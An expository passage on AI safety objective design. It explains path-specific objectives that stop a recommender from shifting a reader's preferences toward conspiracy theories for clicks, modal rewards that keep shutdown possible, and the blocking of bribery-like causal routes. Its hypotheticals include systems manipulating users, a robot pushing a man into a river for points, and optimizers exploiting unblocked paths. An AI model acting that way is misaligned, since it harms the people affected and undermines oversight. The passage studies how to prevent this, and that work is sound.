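The first two seem acceptable, because a site may win readers by offering what they like. The third gives the system a reason to make readers easier to predict. Leaving preferences out of the reward would not help, since changing them still brings in clicks. A designer could not easily reward the right preferences either, because nobody knows what people ought to want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call things like preferences "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose.

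A path-specific objective counts only the effect that travels along the permitted paths. Let U(a, Z) be the number of clicks when the system takes action a and readers have preferences Z. Choose a default action ā, and let Z(ā) be the preferences that readers would have had under it. The system then maximizes

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))

An ordinary system maximizes U(a, Z(a)), where the preferences are the ones its own action produces.

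Suppose a reader called Rosa likes gardening, and the default is a mixed selection of articles. The figures are clicks per hundred recommendations.

| Recommendations | Clicks with the preferences they produce | Clicks with the preferences she would have had anyway | Effect that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed selection | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Gardening | 60 | 57 | +17 |
| Conspiracy theories | 75 | 20 | −20 |

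An ordinary system recommends conspiracy theories, because Rosa will click on them once she believes them. A system with the path-specific objective recommends gardening, because its recommendations are scored as if her preferences had never changed. This objective removes the causal path from the system's action through her preferences to its reward, so the system has no incentive to control those preferences. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same test for their theorem about MONA.

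The system can still respond to changes it did not cause. In a second example, a robot can take a long route for 1 point or a short route for 10, but a person is standing on the short route. An ordinary robot pushes him into a river to get the 10 points. A robot with a path-specific objective plans as if he will stay where he is, so it has nothing to gain by pushing him and takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short route and does not stop to pull him out, because its reward does not depend on what happens to him.

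For the same reason, the recommender can still change people without trying to. Rosa will become somewhat keener on gardening just from reading about it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this kind of incentive with intention, arguing that an agent brings about an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their objective in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them a little.

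### What the recommender's designer has to know

The method is therefore safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that they seldom change for the worse unless somebody tries to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political views may be stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But the articles that most interest a reader might also radicalize him, and a system that was only trying to interest him could then do him serious harm.

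The causal model also has to be correct, which is the most demanding requirement. If the model has no arrow from recommendations to Rosa's habits, the system can benefit from making her check the site every ten minutes. It could even benefit along a permitted path if the designer's measure of loyalty doesn't distinguish a satisfied reader from a compulsive one.

Experiments can't fully supply the model. A company can show conspiracy theories to randomly chosen readers and count their clicks, but it can't show them to Rosa for a month and observe how she would then click if the theories hadn't changed her preferences. Beyond a single step, the designer can calculate the effect that counts toward the objective only in a simulation or with further assumptions. The designer also has to observe preferences at least in part, which is difficult because they are inside people's heads.

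Companies can measure simpler effects. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) examines whether users of a music service would have played an album without the recommendation. A fan who checks an artist's new releases every week would have found the album anyway. Many services withhold recommendations from a small random group, so they can compare that group with other users. However, this comparison gives the total effect along all paths, so a system would get full credit for plays it gained by changing people's tastes.

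Ordinary business data can also be misleading. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows in simulations that common practices, including A/B testing and splitting a system into modules, can bias estimates of recommendations' effects. They leave out information that influenced both what the system recommended and what the user did.

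Someone has to choose the default. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest predicting preferences under a trusted policy, using a rule for how they normally develop, or freezing them as they are. If a site has promoted conspiracy theories for years and its designer takes "carry on as before" as the default, the beliefs the site would keep producing count as natural, and the system gets credit for serving them.

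More recent work has applied causal diagrams to language models. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) puts the diagrams into an agent's instructions and tests the agent on three safety benchmarks, one of which uses an emulated phone. The phone is a more realistic setting than a grid, but a diagram in a prompt only informs the agent's decisions and doesn't remove a path from the reward that trained the agent.

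### Being able to return

Relative reachability depends on what an agent could do, even if the agent never does it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call tasks of this kind modal. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the ability to return but not to use it.

Two houses have the same floor plan. In each, a robot starts in the hall and can go through a cellar door, which opens from both sides in one house but locks behind the robot in the other. A Markov reward gives the same number for going through the door in both houses. If that number is low enough to keep the robot out of the cellar that would trap it, it also keeps the robot out of the harmless one. A reward machine would not help, because the robot's record up to the door is the same in both houses.

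For either house alone, a designer could choose a suitable number. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task in any single environment, some Markov reward ranks all policies correctly. But no Markov reward does so in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. No Markov reward could express the direction task even on one grid.

Skalse and Abate argue against writing a separate reward for each environment, because the designer would have to work out every state from which the robot can return, and reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent learn in environments nobody has analyzed in advance. They instead propose a reward R(s, a, τ), where τ describes how actions change the state. Like the measure of harm from a drug, this reward takes a model of the world as an extra input. Algorithms for some modal tasks already exist, including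 the side-effect penalties above.

Modal rewards would improve the objective for a system with an off-switch, because a reward for keeping shutdown possible distinguishes a working switch from a disconnected one even if nobody ever presses it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further by proposing that a machine maximize a measure of how well people could achieve a wide range of goals. Such an objective would value a citizen's right to force a referendum even if she never used it. But the machine has to estimate what people would do in pursuit of each goal, and it will protect only the abilities included in that estimate.

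### Naming the route

Path-specific objectives come closest to what the earlier cases need, because they can treat two routes to the same end state differently. In the degree example, the two routes are

study → knowledge → answers → register

payment → official → register

If the objective holds the official's behaviour at what it would have been without the payment, a bribe adds nothing to the score, while studying adds as much as before. This would also remove the reason to cut Maya's ropes, since the objective would score her climb as if they were still there.

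But Ben can pay somebody to write his answers, and that payment reaches the register through the answers. Maya's program can suggest stones. The designer has to find and block every such route, because an optimizer can exploit any that remain. It is safer to list the permitted routes and give no credit for the rest, as the office benchmark does with changes to emails and calendars. The drawback is that honest routes nobody thought of also earn no credit. This may be acceptable for forwarding an email, but it would be a serious loss in research or mountaineering.

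A route can also be too coarse to block. Pettit's friends help because of a disposition, and a program can produce that disposition by inviting two people to dinner or by conditioning one of them. In a diagram that reads

program → disposition → help

both methods use the same arrows. Blocking the path denies credit for the dinner too, and leaving it open pays for the conditioning. The designer could add a variable for getting to know each other and give credit only for what passes through it. Somebody would then have to define that variable well enough that a program could not produce it in a laboratory.
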